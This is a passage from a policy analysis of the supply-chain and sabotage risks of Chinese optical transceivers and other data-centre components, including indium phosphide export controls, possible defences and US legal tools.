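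Cignal AI nevertheless concludes that there is "no bona fide security risk". Its points about management access, storage and encryption are good arguments against theft and remote control, but they don't rule out firmware turning off a laser, so that conclusion is too strong. Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant quoted in Schuman's article, makes a narrower claim that fits the evidence better. He says the near-term espionage risk is "thin" and that security chiefs should worry more about their software suppliers and stolen logins.

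China would also have reasons not to use a kill switch. Once investigators traced it, Chinese makers could permanently lose the American customers they depend on. Beijing could pressure American data centres more simply by restricting exports.

### How transceivers differ from Huawei equipment

US officials said that Chinese law compels Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, to cooperate with Beijing's spies and that the company could build backdoors into its equipment (Fortune, 2019). In *Nazak Nikakhtar Testimony* (2024), the trade lawyer and former US official says that Chinese laws require companies to hand over sensitive data whenever the Communist Party requests it.

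The legal argument applies to Innolight as much as to Huawei. The technical one does not, because the devices can do very different things.

| | Huawei router | Standard optical transceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Reads addresses and directs traffic | Converts signals between electricity and light |
| Software | Full network operating system | Small firmware program |
| Management | Over a network, sometimes from outside | Only through the host |
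| Copying or redirecting chosen traffic | Yes | No |
| Disrupting traffic | Potentially across a network | On its own link |

A transceiver maker does not receive its customers' traffic, so it has none to give the Chinese government. The law matters mainly because the government could order the company to alter the firmware in its transceivers.

One Huawei router is therefore much more dangerous than one transceiver, but American data centres have far more Chinese transceivers. Cignal AI estimates that American networks installed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment in total, while all the hyperscalers use the kinds of transceiver that a ban could cover. A fault shared by one supplier's modules could therefore do more damage in the United States than a fault in Huawei's equipment could have.

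### Evidence from other hardware

The best-known allegation of Chinese hardware tampering is disputed. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that some of the servers had reached Apple and Amazon. The article relied on anonymous sources. All three companies denied it, and no one has publicly produced one of the boards. The 2023 trojan survey cites the report as a notable example, but that is not new evidence. Such an implant is technically possible, but the public record does not show that this one existed.

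The evidence on power inverters, which convert electricity from solar panels for the grid, is also thin. In 2025, two unnamed people said that some Chinese inverters contained undocumented communication devices that could bypass firewalls, according to The Watch, a US military magazine. *Experts found rogue devices, including hidden cellular radios, in Chinese-made power inverters* (Paganini, 2025) calls these devices "kill switches", which goes too far, because a hidden radio could carry a shutdown command but doesn't prove that anyone intended to send one. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced a ban on imports of Chinese inverters in July 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026). The ban shows that officials took the risk seriously, but it doesn't confirm the 2025 claims.

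If the inverter reports are right, they matter for transceivers because a hidden radio would provide the outside connection that a module normally lacks. A radio would be harder to use in a transceiver, because the module sits in a metal socket that blocks most radio signals. An antenna would also be fairly easy to spot in a teardown.

Academic research gives firmer evidence that tampering is possible. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) describes a hardware trojan that researchers built to attack a high-security USB drive. It also cites claims, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency intercepted Cisco routers during shipment and modified their firmware. An attacker who can intercept shipments doesn't need the manufacturer's help, so buying from a trusted country wouldn't remove the risk.

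*SerIOS* (2023) considers trojans that a malicious engineer or factory could insert into optical computing chips. *Exploiting Process Variations to Secure Photonic NoC Architectures from Snooping Attacks* (2020) proposes a defence against spying between parts of a single chip. Both are less relevant here than they sound, because neither concerns plug-in modules. The programmable modules described by benjojo and by Tulumello and colleagues are more relevant, and show that a transceiver can inspect traffic at low speeds if someone designs it to.

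In the best-documented Chinese operation of this kind, state-backed hackers known as Volt Typhoon used hijacked American routers to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. Fox News reports that the US Justice Department disrupted the network of hundreds of routers in 2023. The department said that most were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The operation involved no factory tampering. The hackers could reach the routers over the internet, which they cannot do with a transceiver.

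### Defences short of a ban

Encryption in the host deals with much of the risk that data will be stolen or altered, so other defences are needed mainly against sabotage and attacks through the management link.

One option is signed firmware, where the maker adds a cryptographic signature to each version and the module refuses to run firmware without a valid one. This stops outsiders from installing their own code, but a malicious maker can sign malicious firmware. A large buyer could solve this by reviewing the source code and insisting that modules run only versions the buyer has signed.

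Buyers also need a way to check what firmware a module is running. The revision history in OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS) Revision 5.3* (2024) lists commands to authenticate modules and an optional feature that lets the host read firmware back. A readback can reveal accidental changes, but malicious firmware could return a copy of the original firmware instead of itself.

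A stronger check uses separate, trusted hardware to measure the firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes such a system for the company's network cards and switch chips, but does not list plug-in transceivers among the supported devices. Extending the system to transceivers would help only if the buyer trusted whoever supplied the measuring hardware.

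Buyers can also take modules apart to look for unexpected chips or changes to the circuit board. If 1% of a shipment contains a visible alteration, a random sample of 300 modules has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered module. If only one module in 100,000 is altered, the chance is about 0.3%. Teardowns are therefore much better at detecting mass sabotage than a single implant meant for one customer. They can miss changes to firmware or inside a chip. Flavio Villanustre, a corporate security chief whom Schuman quotes, prefers testing and quality controls to a blanket ban.

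Using several suppliers limits the damage from a shared fault, but only if the operator plans where to put each supplier's modules. Suppose half the modules come from a suspect supplier and the operator installs them at random. A link needs a working module at each end, so if all the suspect modules failed, only a quarter of the links would keep working. If the operator used the same supplier at both ends of every link, half would keep working. Using a single supplier throughout each section of the cluster would be better still, because accelerators in the unaffected sections could still reach each other.

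Provenance records help an operator respond once someone finds a problem. Tsukerman argues that buyers need to know who developed the firmware, where each module was made, which subcontractors took part and how updates are delivered. An American company may sell a module that Innolight built, so the brand alone is not enough. With good records, an operator that found one malicious module could quickly locate every other unit with the same firmware or from the same production line.

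## Could China cut off the supply?

China could cut off much of the supply of transceivers, and it already restricts one of the materials inside them. Since February 2025, companies have needed a government licence to export indium phosphide, the main material for high-speed lasers, from China. Licence delays worsened a worldwide shortage, and American negotiators raised the delays before Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in May 2026. Beijing would find it harder to withhold finished modules, because the Chinese companies that make them would lose most of their revenue. It is therefore more likely to restrict materials than modules, at least in peacetime.

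### What gives a chokepoint its power

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that transceivers give China leverage because Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the high-speed modules in American data centres. Energy, telecoms and ordinary cloud companies rely on transceivers too, so a cutoff would affect more than AI. But Innolight and Eoptolink depend on their American customers.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a government can use such ties against other countries. Global networks tend to form hubs, which most of the money, data or goods pass through. A government with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut rivals out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international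 payments. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

The theory fits payments better than transceivers. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival service would struggle to attract members however good its technology. A rival transceiver maker only has to make good modules, so China's power over them lasts only as long as it takes competitors to build factories and get customers to approve their products.

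A manufacturing chokepoint gives a country real power if few suppliers control that stage of production, buyers need a long time to replace them, and the country can bear its own losses from cutting off supply. Chinese optical modules clearly meet the first two conditions. Chinese firms have almost three-quarters of the market at 800G and above, and Counterpoint Research estimates that Western rivals could not replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. It is more doubtful that China could bear the losses.

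### Indium phosphide as a test case

Indium phosphide looks like a weaker chokepoint than finished modules. China produces about 70% of the world's indium, but only one of the three main makers of indium phosphide substrates, AXT, has its factories there. AXT and Sumitomo Electric together make almost 80% of the world's substrates, and JX Advanced Metals makes about 10%, according to the Reuters report *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen, Mo, Martina and colleagues, 2026).

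Beijing did not need to control most of the supply, because even a minority supplier can stop its customers' production when every other supplier is sold out. Other suppliers had little to spare. Sumitomo uses much of its output itself, and a new plant usually takes two to three years to come online.

The controls began with a notice from China's commerce ministry and customs agency. According to Zhou (2026), in *The Material Crunch*, it covers indium phosphide, related production technology, and chemicals such as trimethylindium. Laser makers use these chemicals to grow thin layers on a substrate, so the rules can affect even a company that buys its substrates in Japan. Yicai Global's *China's Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal* describes individual licences valid for up to one year and general licences valid for up to three.

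AXT's results show how the licences worked in practice. Its Chinese subsidiary received its first export permits in late June 2025, and its indium phosphide revenue for that quarter was $3.6 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. That revenue rose to $13.1 million in the next quarter, but then permits slowed again. AXT had forecast total revenue of $27 million to $30 million for the last quarter of 2025, but it took in $23 million. Semiconductor Today's *AXT's Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to the commerce ministry issuing fewer permits than expected.

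By spring 2026, AXT's customers were short of material. Coherent, which buys mainly from AXT, warned of a shortage in early May. About a week later, its chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the business delegation that travelled to China with Trump. Three people familiar with the matter told Chen and colleagues that Anderson went partly to raise the licence delays. US and Chinese negotiators also discussed the issue in Seoul before the summit on 14 and 15 May. Two Taiwanese optical companies, VPEC and LandMark, also had supply disruptions, and LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo.

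According to the same Reuters report, the average price of a 6-inch wafer rose 250% to $5,000 after the controls began, which implies a starting price of about $1,430. The increase adds little to the cost of a module. A 6-inch wafer has an area of about 17,700 square millimetres, so if each laser took up one square millimetre and half of them failed testing, a wafer would yield almost 9,000 working lasers. The price rise would then add about 40 cents per laser, or about $3 for an 800G module with eight lasers. The main harm comes from delays in getting wafers, because a laser maker cannot produce anything without them.

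The amount of material China let through is less clear. Borecraft's *China's InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact*, a blog post, reports that China cleared about 8,000 substrates in August 2025 and about 4,000 in late May 2026, the first batch of that year. The Reuters report does not give these counts. They are probably incomplete, since AXT received its first permits in June 2025 and apparently received more that autumn. The counts are also hard to interpret without the substrate sizes, because a 6-inch wafer has four times the area of a 3-inch one.

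Supply improved after the summit. *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reports that suppliers said in August that China had eased some of its controls on substrates. AXT's indium phosphide revenue reached $54.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT's revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. The timing suggests that Beijing used the licences as a bargaining chip, but AXT was also expanding its factories and raising its prices.

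Some of AXT's growth came from customers in China, who provided more than half of its total revenue in the second quarter. Those sales need no export licence. Licensing helps Chinese laser makers, whether or not Beijing intended it, because they can buy the same wafers as their foreign competitors without waiting for a licence.

The controls caused only part of the shortage. Lumentum buys mainly from the two Japanese suppliers, yet in July it was falling about 30% short of its customers' needs, James (2026) reports in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Chen and colleagues quote an analyst who says Lumentum has sold out through 2028 despite quadrupling its output. In late November, about three months after suppliers reported that China had eased controls, supply was still very tight, according to *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko,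 2026). Demand from AI would probably have caused a shortage anyway, and the licences made it worse for AXT's foreign customers.

Buyers might be expected to abandon a supplier whose government has held up their orders. Some are looking for alternatives, but American companies have also committed to buying more material made in China:

- Coherent agreed to prepay AXT $22.3 million to reserve three years of capacity, according to Wang (2026), in *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed*.
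- Lumentum signed a contract with AXT that runs to the end of 2031 and has already paid a $43.5 million deposit.
- In November 2026, Coherent signed a letter of intent with a Chinese supplier for substrates worth at least $601 million over three years, for its factories in Switzerland and Sweden.
- Applied Optoelectronics made a five-year deal that month with another Chinese supplier, worth $194 million in the first year.

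AXT is also raising up to $545 million to expand its Chinese subsidiary, as Semiconductor Today's *AXT raises private equity financing of up to $545m in Tongmei* reports. Exports from these suppliers will still need Chinese licences. If the deals go ahead, Beijing will have more leverage over American laser makers than it had when the controls began.

In a cutoff, a US stockpile of finished substrates would be more useful than one of indium metal. Stockpiled metal could replace Chinese metal, but factories outside China have little spare capacity to turn it into substrates. However, the government would have to buy the substrates while they are already in short supply.

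### Other minerals and the trade truce

China has used similar controls on other minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. Many observers saw this as retaliation for new US controls on chip technology, according to *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Voice of America, in Alaska Native News, 2026). Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in some data-centre lasers and photodetectors. China restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced global tariffs, and broadened those restrictions in October.

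China's rare earth controls disrupted car, chip and aircraft supply chains around the world, and they seem to have worked as a bargaining tool. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. China suspended many of its controls for a year, and Washington paused a rule that extended US export controls to affiliates of listed companies. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Washington has since extended its pause. The minerals probably helped China win that concession, though they may not have been decisive, since both governments gave something up.

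The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension in September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony had a separate deadline of 27 November. China extended the suspension by two months three days before that deadline, a week after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Both deadlines now fall in January 2027.

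| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Extra 24% tariff on US goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Certain controls on critical minerals, including rare earths, and related technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Restrictions on 27 listed US companies, and port fees on US-linked ships | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and stricter graphite checks | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
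| Ban on exports of dual-use items to US military users | In force |
| Export licences for indium phosphide | In force |

The first three rows draw on *China extends US trade truce by two months* (The Express Tribune, 2026) and *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The next two follow *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026).

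The licence requirement for indium phosphide exports is not tied to either deadline. It applies whether or not the truce continues, so China's commerce ministry can slow shipments without announcing a new restriction. Deliberate delays are also hard to prove, because officials can blame a late licence on paperwork.

Another extension is likely but not certain. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on countries with excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% tariff on China. Beijing had already warned that it might adjust its own tariffs if the United States replaced the ones courts had struck down. But The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) notes that Trump and Xi have met three times this year and plan to meet again at a G20 summit. The two governments are still negotiating a $60 billion package of tariff cuts.

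### Would Beijing withhold finished modules?

Withholding modules would cost China far more than withholding indium phosphide. Innolight's US sales are worth about $1.8 billion a quarter, while AXT's best quarter for indium phosphide brought in $54.3 million, including sales in China. Blocking all of AXT's substrate exports would therefore sacrifice less than a thirtieth of the sales that Innolight alone would lose in a module ban.

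Shares in Chinese optical companies fell after reports that the United States might restrict new Chinese data-centre components (Li, 2026, *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*). A complete Chinese export ban would probably cause a larger fall, because it would also stop exports of existing models.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. Innolight and Eoptolink make many of their American customers' modules in Thailand, where Chinese customs officers have no authority. Beijing could block shipments of Chinese parts to those factories or order the parent companies to stop production there. Either step would be a bigger escalation than delaying permits and could anger the Thai government as well as the American one. Washington could respond by cutting off the signal processors that Chinese companies need for their fastest modules.

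Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Chen and colleagues quote, expects China to focus on materials. He describes a "materials chokepoint" toolkit that lets Beijing slow exports of compounds, substrates and metals without blocking finished products. Slowing material exports is cheaper and easier to reverse than blocking finished products, and officials can target particular companies by choosing which licences to approve.

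But China cannot cut off indium phosphide completely without hurting its own module makers. They still rely on foreign lasers, so a severe substrate shortage abroad would eventually slow production at Innolight. Zhou calls China "both chokeholder and a sufferer" for this reason. The risk to Innolight will shrink as Chinese companies learn to make better lasers, which would make a complete cutoff more tempting.

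### What Beijing has threatened

China's official warnings are firm but vague. On 5 August 2026, China retaliated against new restrictions from the FCC and the US Department of Homeland Security. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) lists measures including tighter controls on drone exports, a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and action against seven US organisations. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the response "generally restrained" and promised further countermeasures if the US added more restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The ministry repeated the threat on 30 October, after the FCC voted to restrict Chinese testing laboratories (Global Times, *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs*, 2026).

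None of the August measures concerned transceivers or indium phosphide, but several resembled the American restrictions that prompted them. A Chinese-language statement carried by Xinhua criticises FCC rules on drones and testing laboratories, and China responded with controls on drone parts and sanctions on a US testing company. If the FCC banned new Chinese transceivers, a similar response would target American optics companies, and China could do this most easily through indium phosphide licences.

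State media have discussed transceivers more directly. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026), a column in a state-run newspaper, argues that American technology companies are often among the first to suffer when disruption threatens US-China supply chains. It warns that American policy could hurt these companies, but it does not threaten to withhold modules.

### Do both sides face ruin?

A rough estimate suggests that a module cutoff would be painful for the United States but not ruinous, so the standoff differs from nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because both would be ruined. At about $1,000 per module and three and a half modules per accelerator, Innolight's quarterly US sales could connect about 500,000 accelerators. The servers for those accelerators would cost some $20 billion at 2024 prices. Including the other Chinese suppliers might roughly double that.

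Wallstreetcn's *磷化铟，再发预警* cites a forecast of $670 billion in capital spending by the largest data-centre operators in 2026, or about $170 billion every three months. Losing Innolight's modules could therefore hold up equipment worth about an eighth of that spending, and losing all Chinese modules perhaps a quarter. These estimates assume that every module goes into a new AI cluster and that buyers have no stocks or other suppliers. Servers waiting for modules would lose value but would still work once the modules arrived. Existing data centres would keep running as long as they had enough spares.

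Innolight would be in a worse position because it depends so heavily on American customers. China as a whole would lose much less, since modules are a small part of its exports. A cutoff could ruin module makers, but it wouldn't ruin either country.

The comparison also fails because a government can restrict trade a little at a time. A small delay in permits hurts a rival without provoking an all-out response, and officials can reverse it when they get what they want. The high cost of a total cutoff therefore gives Beijing little reason to avoid limited pressure, which it has already used with indium phosphide.

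A war over Taiwan would make a cutoff more likely, because Beijing would already have accepted far greater losses than that of Innolight's American sales. Washington might also stop the trade. In either case, American data centres would have to manage with the modules they had in stock and whatever other countries could make.

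## Which other data-centre components raise the same concerns?

Lithium-ion batteries come closest to transceivers, because China dominates world production and no other country could quickly replace what it sells to the United States. Supply of the most advanced memory chips is even more concentrated, but in South Korea. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, yet few come from China. China also makes many of the world's circuit boards and older types of chip, but these totals probably overstate Beijing's power over data centres.

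### Five questions

Country of origin is a poor guide to danger. As *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) explains, heavy dependence on a supplier can matter little if buyers can easily switch, while a small trade flow can be vital if it contains a certified part with no substitute. Five questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. How concentrated is supply?
2. How long would replacement take?
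3. How much other equipment stops without the part?
4. Could it do harm once installed?
5. Which side depends more on the other?

China's power over the supply of transceivers and other parts depends on how concentrated production is, how long it would take to replace Chinese supply, and how much China and its customers depend on each other. The damage from a shortage depends on how much equipment it leaves idle. Harm after installation is a separate problem, because even a part with many suppliers can contain malicious software.

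*Electrotech Moneyball*, a study by Benich, Stewart and Krejsa published by Carnegie Mellon University, also distinguishes the risk of losing supply from the risk of sabotage. If China stopped selling solar panels, installed panels would keep generating electricity and the damage would build up over months, but corrupted control software could shut equipment down immediately.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. Cloud services and the use of AI models scored below 1,800, advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, and the equipment that prints the most advanced chips scored 10,000.

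For transceivers, the score depends on whether one counts companies or countries. At 800G and above, the company shares given earlier produce a score of about 2,000 to 2,300, but treating all the Chinese suppliers as one raises it above 5,300. The country score better reflects exposure to a Chinese cutoff, because the Chinese government could order all its companies to stop selling.

### What the Rhodium Group measured

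*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the United States and its partners across eight layers of technology. The partners are the rest of the G7, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

The study's scale runs from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). Scores are based mainly on share of world supply, so a 51% share scores 2.0, but for some layers they also reflect market size or technical ability. Each layer's score is the average of the scores for related products.

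| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

China leads clearly in raw materials and devices, while the United States leads on its own in cloud services and applications. In semiconductors, the United States needs its partners for a clear lead, because its own score is barely above China's. Goujon and colleagues conclude that only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers.

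Some dependencies that matter to data centres do not appear in the averages. The combined American and partner score of 3.2 for semiconductors includes 3.6 for leading-edge chips but only 2.0 for mature ones, where China has 1.7. The energy score measures how much electricity data centres could get, not who makes transformers or inverters.

The connectivity score covers mobile networks, subsea cables and backbone equipment but has no separate category for the modules inside data centres. On the same scale, Chinese firms' 73% share of fast transceivers would score 2.9, almost as high as China's score for raw materials.

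### Memory chips

AI servers use three main kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data. Conventional DRAM holds what the server is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off.

HBM is a chokepoint controlled by companies in the United States and an allied country. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, have about 85% of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest, according to Goujon and colleagues. That gives a country-level concentration score of 7,450, higher than for transceivers. Accelerators designed for HBM cannot work without it, so the US ban on selling it to China hurts Chinese chip designers. An accident or a war in South Korea could still disrupt supply to American data centres.

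China has a stronger position in the other two kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has over 16% of world DRAM capacity, up from 10% in 2024, and Yangtze Memory Technologies had 13% of the NAND market in early 2026. CXMT's products are two to three years behind the best, and both companies still use foreign manufacturing equipment.

American buyers can get DRAM and NAND from allied suppliers, but those suppliers have moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The resulting DRAM shortage has raised prices and helped CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, grow. If the shortage lasts, Chinese memory will become more tempting to American buyers.

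### Circuit boards and mature chips

Almost every device in a data centre contains a printed circuit board, a layered sheet with copper tracks that connect the chips. In recent years China has made somewhat more than half of the world's boards by value, and the United States about 4%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have made most of the rest.

Factories in many countries can make simple printed circuit boards, but fewer can reliably make the boards AI servers need, which have dozens of layers and very precise tracks. A buyer must also test and approve any replacement, so these complex boards could be a chokepoint. China's overall share of board production isn't enough to tell whether they are, because it also includes boards for televisions and washing machines. A bare board has no software, so the main security risk is that someone adds a malicious chip during assembly.

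Mature-generation chips are made with older processes, generally 28 nanometres and above. They make up nearly 90% of the number of chips sold. China's share of their production rose from about 17% in 2015 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, and Goujon and colleagues expect it to have about half of world capacity by 2030. The United States and its partners now have about 51%.

These totals combine thousands of products that cannot replace one another. A server will not start without the power controllers that regulate its voltage, and redesigning a board around a different controller can take months. But Germany's Infineon and America's Monolithic Power Systems are among the main suppliers for AI servers, so buyers would still have a source if China cut off supplies.

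Server-management controllers are more sensitive than transceivers because a malicious one could do far more harm. They let staff run a server remotely, and they have their own software and network connection. A controller can restart the server or replace its firmware even when the main processor is off. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, designs most of these controllers, so China's 40% share of mature chips is a poor guide to this risk. Buyers also need to know who wrote the firmware, because server makers often modify it.

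### Power equipment

Electrical equipment may account for less than 10% of a data centre's cost, but projects cannot go ahead without it, according to GlobeSt's *Data centers stall as US China trade tensions deepen* (2026).

Transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity supply, are the worst bottleneck. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects circuits. American factories met only 20% of US demand for large power transformers in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*.

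Few of the transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers that the US imports come from China. It accounted for 3% of transformer imports by value in the year to June 2026 and under 1% of circuit-breaker imports, according to Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026). Mexico is the largest source of transformers, with 34% of import value, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). GlobeSt calls China the dominant supplier of electrical equipment, which may be true of world production but not of US transformer imports.

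China matters more for some categories of transformer and switchgear, where Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University puts its share near 30%. CFi.CN's *美国万亿AI基建命门，被中国制造死死卡住* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, cites his estimate and one from Wood Mackenzie's Benjamin Boucher, who puts the overall transformer shortage at 15%. Boucher finds the largest gap in units above 100 megavolt-amperes, where data centres have turned to Chinese makers for faster delivery.

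If China provides 3% of imports and imports make up 80% of supply, losing the Chinese units would raise the overall shortage from 15% to about 17%. Projects that need the largest units could suffer much more.

Import figures also miss Chinese parts inside other countries' products. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that batteries, inverters and transformers from allied countries often contain Chinese components. Jiang's *China quietly profits from US AI boom despite Washington's tech curbs* reports a similar finding by Oxford Economics that China gains from American data-centre spending through Asian supply chains.

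Inverters are a greater security concern than transformers because many of them connect to the internet for monitoring and updates. Chinese exporters accounted for two-thirds of world inverter shipments in 2024, according to Benich and colleagues. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) puts the share at 70% to 90% for essential grid components, but that includes batteries and control systems. American dependence is falling. China's inverter exports to the United States fell 34% by value between 2022 and 2025, according to Rystad Energy.

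Benich and colleagues argue that the large inverters at power plants could do much more damage than the small household ones that public concern has focused on. They also describe a December 2025 attack on more than 30 facilities connected to Poland's grid, in which Russian state hackers targeted controllers and remote-access systems and ignored passive hardware such as solar panels.

Data centres use batteries to keep servers running during power cuts and, increasingly, to draw less power from the grid at busy times. China supplied 50% of US lithium-ion battery imports by value in the year to June 2026, South Korea 15% and Japan 13%. Rystad Energy concludes that no other country could make up for the loss of Chinese supply. Canary Media, a clean-energy news site, puts China's share of the world's lithium-ion cells at roughly 80%. Chinese battery makers also have a huge home market in electric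 cars, so they need American customers less than Innolight does.

A battery cutoff would still cause less immediate trouble than a transceiver cutoff, because installed batteries would keep working and new data centres could use bulkier lead-acid batteries for backup. A battery's cells contain no software, so the security risk comes from the management system, which controls charging and often connects to outside networks. Canary Media reports that developers could limit this risk by buying the "dumb" equipment from China and the control electronics elsewhere. But the Atlantic Council writes that China also dominates production of battery management systems, so alternatives may be limited.

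### Which parts are real chokepoints?

The table compares these components with transceivers. The shares measure different things, and the last four columns are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Component | Chinese share | US and allied share | Replacement | Stops other equipment? | Harm once installed | More dependent side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers, 800G and above | At least 73% | At most 27% | Over a year | Yes | Can cut its own link | China |
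| High-bandwidth memory | Almost none | Almost all | Years | Yes | Low | China |
| Conventional memory | 16% of DRAM capacity, 13% of NAND sales | Most of the rest | Possible, but supply is tight | Yes | Low | China |
| Circuit boards | Over half | Most of the rest | Slow for complex boards | Yes | Low | Unclear |
| Mature chips | 40% | 51% | Varies by chip | Yes | High for management controllers | Unclear |
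| Transformers | 3% of US imports | 48% from South Korea, Mexico and Canada | Over two years | Yes | Low | Neither |
| Inverters | Two-thirds of world shipments | Most of the rest | Getting easier | Only on-site power | High for large units | Unclear |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 50% of US imports | 28% from South Korea and Japan | Years | Partly | High for management systems | United States |

Transceivers and batteries are the only components that clearly have a large Chinese share of supply and would be slow to replace, though the most complex circuit boards may also qualify. A transceiver cutoff would stop more equipment than a battery cutoff, but it would also hurt China more. Chinese origin is less of a security concern for battery cells and solar panels, because they can do little harm once installed.

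Benich and colleagues propose three levels of policy based on the same distinction. They want domestic control of the most consequential technology, such as battery management systems, and allied suppliers for parts with moderate risks. They would let companies buy simple hardware from any country, with basic safeguards.

The test excludes some components that every data centre needs. Steel server racks, for example, are essential for installing servers, but many metalworking firms could quickly make more, and a steel frame cannot run malicious code. Racks would fail the test even if every one came from China. Benich and colleagues add that governments already accept some Chinese parts in sensitive equipment, including the F-35 fighter jet.

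*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) offers another way to narrow the category, arguing that a product deserves special state attention only if markets will not deal with the risk themselves. A data-centre company will pay for a second supplier to protect its own profits, but it has less reason to pay for protection against wider harm, such as a shortage that weakens American negotiators in a trade dispute.

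Officials could still interpret a word like "concentrated" loosely to suit a favoured industry, so they should set thresholds in advance. They might require that China controls more than half of supply, that replacement takes over a year, and that a missing part holds up equipment worth at least ten times as much as the part. Transceivers meet all three conditions, and a missing module can idle servers worth about 40 times its price. Transformers fail the first condition because China does not control more than half of supply, and batteries are borderline.

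Fixed thresholds can miss a small supplier in a tight market, as the indium phosphide shortage showed. So officials should also compare China's sales with the spare capacity of other suppliers. The largest transformers deserve more attention on that measure than a 3% import share suggests.

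## What can the US government do to keep Chinese components out, and what has it done?

The US government can refuse to buy Chinese components, tax them at the border or keep them off the American market. Only a market ban would stop a cloud company from buying Chinese transceivers, and Washington has not yet imposed one. Officials have drafted a ban on new models, but there was no sign of a published rule in early December 2026.

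### Five legal tools

The Pentagon keeps a list of firms it considers Chinese military companies, called the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. A company can qualify through ties to China's armed forces or to Beijing's programme for sharing technology between civilian firms and the military. Since 30 June 2026, the law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies. From June 2027 it will also bar the Pentagon from buying their finished products through other suppliers, though it exempts components. Innolight was added to the list in June 2026, but it sells mainly to cloud companies, so it probably lost few sales as a result. It went ahead with its Hong Kong share sale the following month.

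Section 889 of a 2019 defence law goes further but names only five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Federal agencies cannot buy telecoms or surveillance equipment from them, or sign contracts with companies that use it in important systems. A cloud company with government customers therefore has to keep Huawei equipment out of its own network. But the law exempts equipment that cannot route user traffic or make its contents visible. An ordinary transceiver might be exempt even if Congress added Innolight to the list.

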